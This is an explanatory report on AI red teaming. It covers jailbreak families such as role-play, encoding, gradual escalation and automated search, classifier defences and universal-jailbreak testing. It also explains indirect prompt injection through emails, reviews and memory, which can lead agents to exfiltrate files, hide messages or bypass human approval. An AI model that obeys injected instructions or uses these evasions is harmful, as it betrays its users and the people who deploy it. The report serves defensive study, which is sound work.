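# Jailbreaks, prompt injection and data leakage as AI red-team findings, and how cloud context sets their priority

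## What AI red teaming tests and what a finding contains

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find its failures before an adversary does. The name comes from information security, where a "red team" simulates attacks on an organisation's computers. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) treats AI red teaming as an extension of that practice. The usual target is an application built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives.

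A finding documents one failure, the evidence for it and the conditions under which it occurred. Most findings are jailbreaks (a user gets a model to produce what its rules forbid), prompt injections (a model wrongly treats some input as instructions) or leaks of sensitive data. How much a finding matters depends heavily on the system around the model.

### The parts of a deployed AI application

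For example, an online kitchen equipment shop might have a support assistant on its website. When a customer asks where an order is, the message goes to the assistant's endpoint, the network address where it accepts requests. Anyone on the internet can reach this endpoint, while a similar assistant for the shop's own staff might be reachable only from inside the company network.

A guardrail, which is a filter or classifier that inspects a model's inputs or outputs, may check the message first. The application then combines the message with the system prompt, the standing instructions in which the shop's developers tell the model to be polite, discuss only the shop's products and never promise a refund above a certain sum. The customer normally doesn't see these instructions. The Japan AI Safety Institute explains that the application simply joins the two texts end to end. The model therefore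 receives a single run of text, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that no cryptographic barrier separates instructions from data within it. A model can learn to give the developers' instructions more weight, but nothing forces it to.

The model also reads text from documents. To answer a question about a frying pan, the application finds relevant passages in the returns policy, the manual and perhaps some customer reviews, and adds them to what the model reads. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Unlike the returns policy, which the shop wrote, the reviews come from strangers.

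The model often belongs to another company, which has trained its own rules into it and runs it on its own machines. The Japan AI Safety Institute says testers should attack the whole system, because the application around the model may be insecure even if the provider has tested the model well.

Suppose the shop also lets the assistant call tools that look up orders, issue refunds and send email. The assistant is now an agent, a model that can act through other software. The tools run in the shop's cloud account, on rented computers and storage, under a cloud identity, which is a role or service account that determines what a program may access. The principle of least privilege is to give this identity only the permissions its task needs, such as reading the table of orders, but a shop in a hurry may give it access to the entire customer database. Network rules determine where the tools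 can send traffic. Security engineers call outgoing traffic egress, and they call it exfiltration when an attacker moves data out to a place the attacker controls. The endpoint's cloud context consists of its exposure, the identities and their permissions, the network rules and the data within reach.

Wiz, a cloud-security company, divides a customer-facing chatbot into similar layers in a 2026 product announcement. The chatbot has a public endpoint with a faulty login check, badly configured guardrails, a model trained on sensitive data, and tools that can read and expose that data. Wiz says that each layer may look harmless by itself and that only the combination makes the attack possible. The chatbot is hypothetical and Wiz sells software for spotting such combinations, so the example shows how the layers fit together but not how often these flaws occur together.

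### Jailbreaks, injections and leaks

In a jailbreak, the attacker is typically the user, who, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes, controls the model's input directly. The boundary that fails is the provider's rules about what the model may produce. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) observes that in many jailbreaks it is unclear who the victim is. If a customer coaxes the kitchen shop's assistant into explaining how to commit a crime, the eventual victim may be someone with no connection to the shop, while the shop mostly suffers embarrassment.

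Prompt injection is an abuse of authority in which the model treats text it should only process as an instruction, and carries it out with powers that belong to someone else. The injection is direct if the user types it, for example to override the shop's limit on refunds, and the shop then bears the cost. It is indirect if it arrives in content that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or one of those reviews. The victim is then often the user, because the assistant follows a stranger's instructions while acting on the user's behalf and with access to the user's order. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes the two by who is entitled to give commands. Jailbreaks and direct injections come from an authorized user who asks for something they shouldn't, whereas the author of an indirect injection had no right to give the assistant any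 instructions.

A leak breaks confidentiality by giving information to someone with no right to it, and it harms whoever owns the information or appears in it. The recipient may be an attacker, or a customer who asked an innocent question of an application that fetches documents without checking who is asking.

One attack can fit more than one of these labels, because they describe different aspects of an attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target and an injection by how it works. A leak could be defined by its result. By the survey's definitions, forcing a support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection that breaks only the application's rules. A forbidden request to a model with no system prompt can be a jailbreak but not an injection, because the attacker has no one else's instructions to override.

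In practice, usage is looser. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, revised its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP counts as prompt injection any input, from a legitimate or malicious user, that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. This definition covers most jailbreaks, which have no separate entry in the ten categories listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Prompt injection ranks first on that list and disclosure of sensitive information second. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement more than recorded attacks, so it is better evidence of what worries security staff than of what has gone wrong.

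The programmer Simon Willison warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking tend to dismiss it, because they regard a model's forbidden outputs as its vendor's embarrassment. He had intended the name to recall SQL injection, an older attack on programs that paste a user's text into a database command, but readers who did not know that attack guessed that the term meant typing something bad into a chatbot. The two also differ technically. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) points out that an agent that resists jailbreaks may still be open to direct injection, because the injected task can be acceptable in itself. For example, revealing how a company calculates its prices is fine during an internal audit but is a failure when a customer talks the assistant into it against the developer's instructions.

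One attack can involve all three. Suppose someone posts a review of the frying pan that contains text meant for the assistant. When a customer later asks about the pan, the application retrieves the review and the model treats the text as instructions, which is an injection. The provider has trained the model to refuse to pass on personal details, but the review's wording gets past that refusal, which is a jailbreak. The assistant then looks up the customer's address and sends it to the reviewer, which is a data leak. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes similar sequences, in which an injection gives the attacker access and a jailbreak then widens what the attacker can do. A report that calls the attack only a "data leak" leaves out the other points where it could be stopped, and who could stop it there. The shop can keep reviews away from an assistant that holds customer data, or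 limit what its cloud identity may read, but only the provider can retrain the model.

### Microsoft's 100 products

The best-known public account of AI red teaming at scale is a whitepaper that Microsoft's AI Red Team, set up in 2018, published in January 2025 about its testing of 100 generative AI products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that the team had run 80 operations since 2021, and that 45% of the products were applications and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, Microsoft's name for assistants inside other software. About three quarters of the products were therefore software built around a model.

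In its whitepaper, Microsoft distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark runs a fixed set of test prompts on a model and produces a score, which makes models easy to compare but misses any harm that nobody wrote a prompt for. Red teamers imitate real attackers against a finished product and look for anything that goes wrong. Microsoft also argues that weaknesses in the surrounding system often matter more than weaknesses in the model, because an attacker will take the easiest way in. In one of its cases, the flaw was in an outdated video-processing component, a kind of problem security teams dealt with long before language models.

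The two activities have since become harder to tell apart. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that automated red teaming, which runs large batches of attacks and counts the successes, has come to resemble a benchmark. It also notes that researchers disagree about what red teaming can establish. Some think it cannot properly assess harms that arise when people use a system in everyday life. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described red teaming as a qualitative exercise that can help prepare for quantitative tests.

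Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) draws on twelve months of attacks on deployed agents and adds seven categories of failure to a list from April 2025. The failure that the team exploited most consistently was the bypass of human approval, the step at which an agent must ask a person before it acts. Some bypasses relied on fatigue, because people who face enough approval requests stop reading them. Indirect injection remained the most reliable way into a system. The update also gives more weight to leaked system prompts, which many developers dismiss. Such a leak mostly hurts the owner's reputation in a simple chatbot, but in an agent it can reveal which tools exist and what triggers a request for approval. Many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on these details, which the agent often disclosed when asked.

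Microsoft adds that testing a model alone will not reveal several of these failures, which strengthens the case it made in 2025. The announcement describes frequencies with words such as "high" and "very high" and gives no counts, so the ordering of the failures is more reliable than any impression of their rates.

### What a usable finding records

The shop's developers need enough detail to reproduce a failure, judge it, and later check that a fix has worked. A report that says only "The assistant gave away a customer's address" doesn't give them that. The following invented example for the kitchen shop shows the minimum detail a finding should contain.

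| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Target and version | Support assistant, test copy; model version, system prompt and guardrail settings as of 3 March |
| Access needed | Anonymous visitor to the public website; no inside knowledge |
| Goal | Obtain another customer's delivery address |
| Attempts | 40, of which 6 succeeded |
| Evidence | Full conversations, plus the database log that shows each lookup |
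| Effect | The assistant displayed a test customer's real record; the refund tool stayed out of reach |

The version matters because providers update models and developers rewrite system prompts, so an undated finding soon becomes impossible to check. Access covers both where the attack starts and what the testers know about the system. The starting point matters because far more people can visit a website than can log in as staff. For knowledge, the Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes black-box tests, in which the testers know nothing of the system's internals, from white-box tests, in which they know them well, and grey-box tests in between. A failure that testers could produce only after reading the source code may still be serious, but it would have been harder for an outsider to find.

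Testers need to define what counts as success for each goal before they start. For jailbreaks, they also need a baseline. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates a safety evaluation, which gives the system a plain hazardous request, from a jailbreak evaluation, which measures whether the system becomes less safe when an adversarial technique alters that request. If the system complies with the plain request, the testers have found a missing safeguard, not a jailbreak.

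The record should include the number of attempts because a model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may succeed the next day, and vice versa. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the defined goal, is 15% in the example. The same six successes would indicate a different problem if they came from six attempts or six thousand.

The evidence in a finding is the exact input and output, with logs. The Japan AI Safety Institute would add why the testers judged the attack a success and whether the system's operators noticed it. It warns that automated tools report many false successes, and it wants experts to confirm reported successes by hand. An attack's effect also needs to be confirmed. An assistant can write "your refund is on its way" without issuing a refund, so testers need to check the payment records.

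Commercial tools already fill in much of this automatically. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform from the company Dreadnode. Each finding includes a severity level, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the target complied, the input and response, the attack method, tags for the relevant standards and a link to the whole conversation. The platform derives severity from the score and the type of goal. Neither depends on the deployment, so unless a human reviewer changes it, the same output gets the same severity level whether the model runs in an empty test account or beside a payroll database.

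*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) cites a comparison that found red teaming of generative AI fragmented and lacking the structured reports that help owners of conventional systems act on testers' findings. A common format may come from a new manual with an eight-phase method, listed on the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, one phase measures what data an attack exposed and how far the damage could spread, and another calls for scoring that other testers can reproduce. In July the manual was still a draft open for public comment.

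### More findings than a team can fix

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* notes that a single automated assessment can run to hundreds or thousands of trials. If one trial in twenty succeeded, a thousand trials would leave the kitchen shop with fifty successes to review. Many would be variants of one weakness, but someone has to establish that, and a confirmed failure in a model rarely has a clean fix. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends layers of filters and other defences but concedes that none of them reliably prevents an attack. It also says that weaknesses that cause no direct harm still need correcting, because attackers can use them in further attacks, and it tells managers to set priorities by urgency and risk. Both recommendations are sensible, but a team with two engineers cannot correct every weakness and has to prioritise.

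Any ranking has to weigh severity, which is how much harm a finding could do if exploited, against exploitability, which is how easily an attacker could use it in a given deployment. Cloud context affects both. The review that misleads the kitchen shop's assistant is a nuisance if the assistant can only quote the returns policy, but it is an emergency if the assistant's cloud identity can read every customer's record and its network rules allow that data to be sent out. Security engineers use the term "attack path" for a chain of conditions like this, which leads from a point an attacker can reach to something worth attacking. Companies such as Wiz now sell products that trace these paths by combining red-team findings with cloud data.

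## Jailbreaks and why they get past a model's rules

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to continue text. Its developers then train it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. This safety training usually doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer those requests, so a jailbreak can still elicit it.

### Two weaknesses in safety training

Most explanations of jailbreaks go back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two causes. One is competing objectives. A model can usually be helpful and safe at once, but an attacker can make these aims conflict by writing a request that the model can refuse only by ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or writing something very improbable. In one test, the researchers told GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to start its reply with a cheerful opening. GPT-4 had learned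 to obey such innocuous instructions, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows a cheerful opening. It answered seven of 32 forbidden requests, compared with two when the researchers dictated a plain greeting instead.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation, which means pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does. GPT-4 learned a common computer encoding during pretraining, but its safety training probably included no requests written that way. It answered 11 of the 32 requests when the researchers encoded them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, answered only one, mostly because it couldn't interpret the encoded text.

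The researchers tried about 30 methods and labelled the replies by hand. The best method combined several techniques, none of which worked on more than half of the requests by itself. The combination worked on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. The requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, so safety training should have covered them.

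Both models are now obsolete, but researchers can still test the prediction that Wei and colleagues drew from their explanation, which was that larger models would not solve the problem. The training method behind GPT-4 penalises a model for drifting too far from its pretrained behaviour, so safety training involves a trade-off at any model size. Safety training also has to cover each new ability that a larger model acquires.

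Later evidence fits this prediction. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a month-long public contest with the security company Gray Swan in which people tried to make 22 models misbehave as agents. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, the models' scores on a hard science benchmark explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attacks from the contest. The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

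The two causes are still a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, so they could confirm the causes only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) described the specific reasons for these failures as poorly understood.

### The families of jailbreak

The best-known techniques are role-play and fictional framing, in which the attacker asks the model to play a character or write a story where the forbidden material seems to belong. These attacks exploit competing objectives, because a model that helps novelists has learned to write villains, and it treats staying in character as another instruction to follow. Training against them works up to a point. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the 2023 tests, and Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic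 had trained it to do so. But it also refused a harmless request in the same framing, and it remained vulnerable to other attacks.

Disguised text exploits mismatched generalisation. The attacker encodes the request, misspells its sensitive words or splits them into pieces, and the model recovers the meaning but doesn't recognise the request as a kind it learned to refuse. Less-used languages can work the same way, because a model may have learned a language well enough to answer questions in it but seen few safety examples in it. Disguised text is also harder for guardrails to catch, because they are often smaller models than the one they protect. UK AISI notes that an attacker and a capable model can converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

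Gradual pressure spreads an attack over a conversation. The attacker starts with a general question, then escalates by referring to the model's earlier replies. Each step is only slightly worse than something the model has already agreed to. No single message looks alarming, so a defence that judges messages one at a time is likely to miss the attack.

Very long inputs allow other attacks. An attacker who can supply the conversation history may fill it with invented exchanges in which the model has already complied. Because the model learned in pretraining to continue patterns, it is then more likely to comply with the real request. An attacker can also scatter the parts of a request through a long, harmless document and ask the model to put them together. A filter may find nothing objectionable in any one passage.

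Some attackers use a program to search for jailbreaks. It changes an input repeatedly, checks how the target model responds and keeps the changes that help. The result may be a string of characters that means nothing to a human reader. Some of these programs need access to the model's internals, while others need only its replies. They work because any learned boundary between permitted and forbidden input is wrong in places, and a program can keep trying inputs for far longer than a person to find those places.

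Images and audio give attackers more kinds of input. A model that accepts images can read a request written in one, but its refusal training may have used mainly typed text. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of attacks on models that handle several media, attributes these attacks to the same two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed. By the same reasoning, a spoken request might get past training done on text.

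Attackers can combine most of these techniques, which makes them much harder to train against. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents evidence that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination is unlike anything in its safety training. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 techniques from research papers, public code and online forums, and calculated that these could produce more than 100 million attacks. Developers can't train a model against each one, so they have to hope that what it learns from some of them carries over to the rest.

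### Consumer products in late 2024

Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, published in early 2025, reports how well 17 popular chatbots and writing tools resisted well-known jailbreak techniques. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. Its researchers tested the products as they were in November 2024, and expected the products' makers to have added strong protections of their own to those of the underlying models.

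The researchers worked by hand because the products' web pages were hard to test automatically. Their eight goals were to elicit five kinds of harmful content, such as malware and encouragement of self-harm, and three kinds of leak. For each goal, they used six strategies that need only one message and two that need a conversation. They wrote five prompts for each strategy and ran each prompt five times, which came to 3,400 attempts per goal across the 17 products.

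Every product was vulnerable to some of the attacks. In attempts to elicit harmful content, single-message strategies succeeded 21% to 28% of the time, depending on the goal, and conversations succeeded 40% to 55% of the time. Unit 42 concluded that conversations work better, but acknowledged that the comparison was uneven because it had chosen the two strongest conversational strategies it knew and single-message strategies of varying strength. Storytelling, a single-message strategy, was the most successful of all, at 52% to 74%, followed by role-play at 49% to 70%.

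A famous older prompt that tells the model to adopt a persona without restrictions succeeded in fewer than 10% of attempts. Unit 42 thinks developers had trained their models against it. If so, the training worked against that prompt, but role-play attacks as a group still succeeded more than half the time. Attempts to extract training data or personal information almost always failed.

### Classifiers around the model

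Safety training changes the model itself, while a classifier used as a guardrail can stop an exchange even when the model fails to refuse. An input classifier estimates whether a message seeks forbidden material. An output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off midway. Anthropic calls its versions Constitutional Classifiers because the company generates their training examples from a written set of rules, or constitution.

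*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved this defence. The older system checked inputs and outputs with separate classifiers. Attackers got past the input classifier by scattering a request through harmless material, and past the output classifier by having the model reply in a code that made sense only when read with the question. Anthropic therefore built an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply together with the message that prompted it.

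This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so Anthropic next added a lighter classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the heavier classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. It uses the model's activations, which are the internal numbers the model produces as it writes. The probe takes a sum of these, weighted by learned values, and converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Anthropic averages this score over neighbouring words so that one odd word does not trigger a block. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. It also tends to make different mistakes from an external classifier, so the two work better together than alone.

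To test each version, Anthropic offered red-teamers bounties to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across most forbidden requests in a subject. The testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an undefended model would give.

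| Version | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Running cost (older system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding an attack that got it to answer all eight questions in that much detail. Four attacks on the older system had done so, after an average of 27 hours' work each.

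The cost saving is certain, but the gain in robustness is less certain than the falling counts suggest. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would reduce that to one or none about one time in nine. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounties during the series, and its bounty hunters were not the strongest attackers available. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with much effort and automated tools.

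A disguise that gets an attack past a guardrail, such as making the model write in code, may also make the model's answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the disguises that had beaten the older classifiers to a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

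Classifiers also block legitimate work. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, because programmers looking for flaws to fix ask similar questions to criminals looking for flaws to exploit. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for details of a nerve agent, so a chemical weapons classifier can be strict while blocking fewer legitimate requests.

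### How far determined testers still get

By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, but they had become much harder to find in some systems. In tests of protections against biological misuse on two models released six months apart, an expert broke the first model's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known method, while the second's took more than seven hours and a new attack. The institute attributes the added difficulty to more layers of defence, including classifiers.

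The improvement was uneven because companies concentrate their defences on a few subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of UK AISI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Models with publicly downloadable weights are even harder to protect, because anyone running one can switch off the classifiers and remove the trained refusals with little effort.

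These times come from tests by unusually well-equipped attackers. OpenAI gave the institute's testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off certain protections so that the testers could examine others separately. An outsider without this help would probably need longer to find a jailbreak, but if someone publishes one, the next attacker needs only minutes.

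Automation may also reduce the work needed to find jailbreaks. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

In a comparison published through the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm and colleagues measured what an attacker could do in July 2026 with much simpler methods. They assembled 1,000 random combinations of their 67 techniques and 500 combinations chosen by experts. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous subjects. The table shows how many were universal.

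| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

The last two models may still be breakable despite their zeros, because Timm and colleagues left out every method that adapts to the target's replies, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking and much of what a skilled human does. The security company Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report that accompanies a model), UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These jailbreaks kept working through long tasks with tools and did not seem to reduce the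 model's hacking ability. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. GPT-5.6 could therefore resist 1,500 ready-made attacks and still be jailbroken by experts who had time to adapt.

The system cards from September 2026 report further progress. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no success rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the outside firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to write working exploits for known software flaws and found no universal jailbreak. It also reports that an automated attacker from Gray Swan obtained useful information on two of 200 harmful or borderline questions.

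Seventy-four hours is a short time, however. The one attack on Anthropic's exchange classifier that got answers to all eight weapons questions took 100 hours to find. The Trajectory Labs testers also made some progress without a jailbreak in the usual sense. In ten sessions, they split the task into small requests that Anthropic's policy allows and never told the model what the requests were for. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, though only after a second, weaker model had supplied crucial parts. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time has little evidence of misuse when every exchange is legitimate.

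On this evidence, classifiers have increased the time a jailbreak takes from minutes to many hours for the subjects and models they cover, which is enough to deter casual attackers. A skilled and patient team should still expect to succeed sometimes, and Anthropic itself considers a fully robust model "probably impossible". For most businesses, the more important limit is coverage, because classifiers trained to recognise weapons questions will not enforce the kitchen shop's cap on refunds.

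### What a jailbreak shows about an endpoint

A jailbreak finding proves that someone could get a model to break a rule under the recorded conditions, which include everything around the model. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its production classifiers, the model handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the bare API. A jailbreak that a researcher demonstrates on the bare model may therefore fail at the kitchen shop's endpoint. The shop's system prompt can also give an attacker something to exploit, so that a jailbreak works there but fails on the bare model.

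A model that breaks its rules may still give a useless answer. UK AISI warns that its compliance measure does not capture whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could follow it. Wei and colleagues counted any reply that addressed the forbidden request as a success, whatever its quality.

A dispute in June 2026 showed how much this distinction can matter. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older and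 weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration. The bypass was real, but by this account it gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other tools. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though US government researchers who tested the safeguards also judged them extraordinarily strong. The company's draft severity scale for jailbreaks now starts with what an attacker gains beyond existing tools.

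The owner of an endpoint is usually most concerned about attackers gaining access to data or systems, and getting a forbidden answer doesn't prove they have it. If a visitor persuades the kitchen shop's assistant to write an insulting poem about the shop's customers, the poem doesn't show that the assistant can reach their records. A tester would still have to get the assistant to make a forbidden lookup and confirm that the lookup had worked.

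## Prompt injection, direct and indirect

A tester who wants the kitchen shop's assistant to make a forbidden lookup will usually try prompt injection. The attack is possible because of how a model receives its input, a weakness no developer has yet removed.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

The system prompt, the customer's question, the retrieved reviews and the model's earlier replies all reach the model as a single run of text, so the application separates them with role tags. These tags label each stretch as coming from the system prompt, the user, the model's private reasoning, its replies or a tool. Developers train models to give these sources different amounts of authority, with the system prompt taking priority over the user. The model should treat anything a tool returns, such as a web page or a review, as information and never as instructions.

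To the model, though, a tag is just more text, and it has to learn from examples what the tag means. In those examples, users' messages sound like requests and a model's reasoning sounds like reasoning, so a model can usually work out the source from the style alone. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models do this, and that injections work because text that sounds like a trusted source gets that source's authority, whatever its tag.

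The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of several models to find out which source a model assigns to a piece of text. Anthropic uses the same kind of probe to screen for jailbreaks. The researchers put identical passages of ordinary web text inside each of the five tags and trained the probes to tell the tags apart. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only how the tags affect the activations. The researchers then tried the probes on a conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning. It scored 83% with no tags and 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's words.

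For an agent, the dangerous case is text that sounds like a user's request but comes from a tool. Ye and colleagues simulated this by retagging users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. In the four models they examined, the messages' score as user text stayed between 76% and 88%, when it would have fallen to about zero if the models had relied on the tags.

The same score, available before the model wrote anything, predicted whether an attack would work. The researchers told an agent to summarise web pages in which they had hidden a command to send a secret file to an outside server. They kept the command the same but wrote 212 versions of the text around it, some of which stated that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent followed the command 2% of the time when the command's user score was in the lowest band and 70% when it was in the highest.

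Imitating the model's own reasoning was also effective. In another test of file theft, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one. Adding a passage written in the style of the model's reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. The same technique worked as a jailbreak. Making the same argument in a different style cut the jailbreak's success rate from 61% to 10%, but keeping the style and replacing the argument with an absurd one made almost no difference.

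The probes need access to a model's activations, so Ye and colleagues used them only on four openly available models with at most 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models may distinguish sources better. But imitated reasoning also jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-5 models in 17% to 52% of attempts, so the weakness probably isn't limited to small models.

In direct injection, the model similarly confuses the user with the developer. A customer who wants a bigger refund may write text that resembles the shop's own instructions. The shop may also have weakened those instructions by making them too long. The probes showed that the further text is from the beginning, the less the model registers it as part of the system prompt, and inserting more system tags did not help. A refund limit at the end of a long system prompt may therefore be easier to override than one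 at the start.

### From a stranger's text to a tool call

Direct injection requires access to the assistant, but indirect injection only requires a place to write text that the assistant will read. One of the test scenarios in Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, shows how little else the attacker needs.

A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An attacker has already sent the user an email that looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant calls its email tool, which returns the inbox, including the attacker's email. If the model mistakes the instruction for something the user wants, it writes a second tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what it should do.

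Ordinary software then carries out the call with the user's access to the mailbox. It can check that the user gave the assistant permission to mark messages as read, but not who prompted the assistant to do it. The user gets a tidy summary and misses the deadline. Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy, because an outsider has tricked it into misusing its real authority.

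The attacker in this example never logs in, guesses a password or exploits a bug in the email software. The damage the attack can do depends on the assistant's permissions. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that some attacks may work without any direct input from the user. For example, an assistant that summarises each new email automatically will read an attacker's email as soon as it arrives.

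### Entry points and goals

Red teams usually classify an injection by where the text enters and what the attacker wants it to do. The memory example in this table is invented. The other examples come from Dziemian and colleagues and from Unit 42's research on live websites.

| Entry point | How the attacker's text gets there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The attacker publishes a page, or posts a comment or advert on someone else's | A page for a scam product tells an AI reviewer to approve its advert |
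| Email | The attacker sends it to the victim | A marketing email hides a deadline from the user |
| Document | The attacker submits or shares a file | A CV tells a screening program to rate the applicant highly |
| Code repository | The attacker adds a comment or proposes a change | A coding agent that should fix a bug inserts a backdoor |
| Tool output | The attacker fills in a field that a service later returns | A product review makes a shopping assistant post one star instead of five |
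| Memory | The attacker gets an agent to save text that it will read again later | A false "preference" changes the agent's advice for months |

These categories overlap, since an agent normally reads a web page through a tool, but they help show who could carry out an attack. Anyone can send an email, but only a few colleagues may be able to edit a private repository. Memory is unusual because the attack outlasts the conversation it started in, so a finding about memory should record both when the agent saved the text and when it acted on it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The attacks included one on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and one that poisoned an agent's memory.

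Attackers have three main goals. The first is to obtain data. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw, meant that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose business information. The second is to make the agent do something, such as make a payment, delete files or run a program. Ye and colleagues cite a demonstration in which an emailed invitation let attackers locate the victim and turn on a boiler. The third is to change an answer, for example to promote a product or bury a bad review. This requires no tools, so even an assistant with no permissions can give its user advice that an attacker wrote.

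### Two public competitions

The largest tests of injection have been public contests with prizes. Gray Swan followed its 2025 contest with the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in 2026, which involved UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| | 2025 challenge | 2026 Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Targets | 44 behaviours | 41 scenarios |
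| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | about 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 3.4% | 3.2% |
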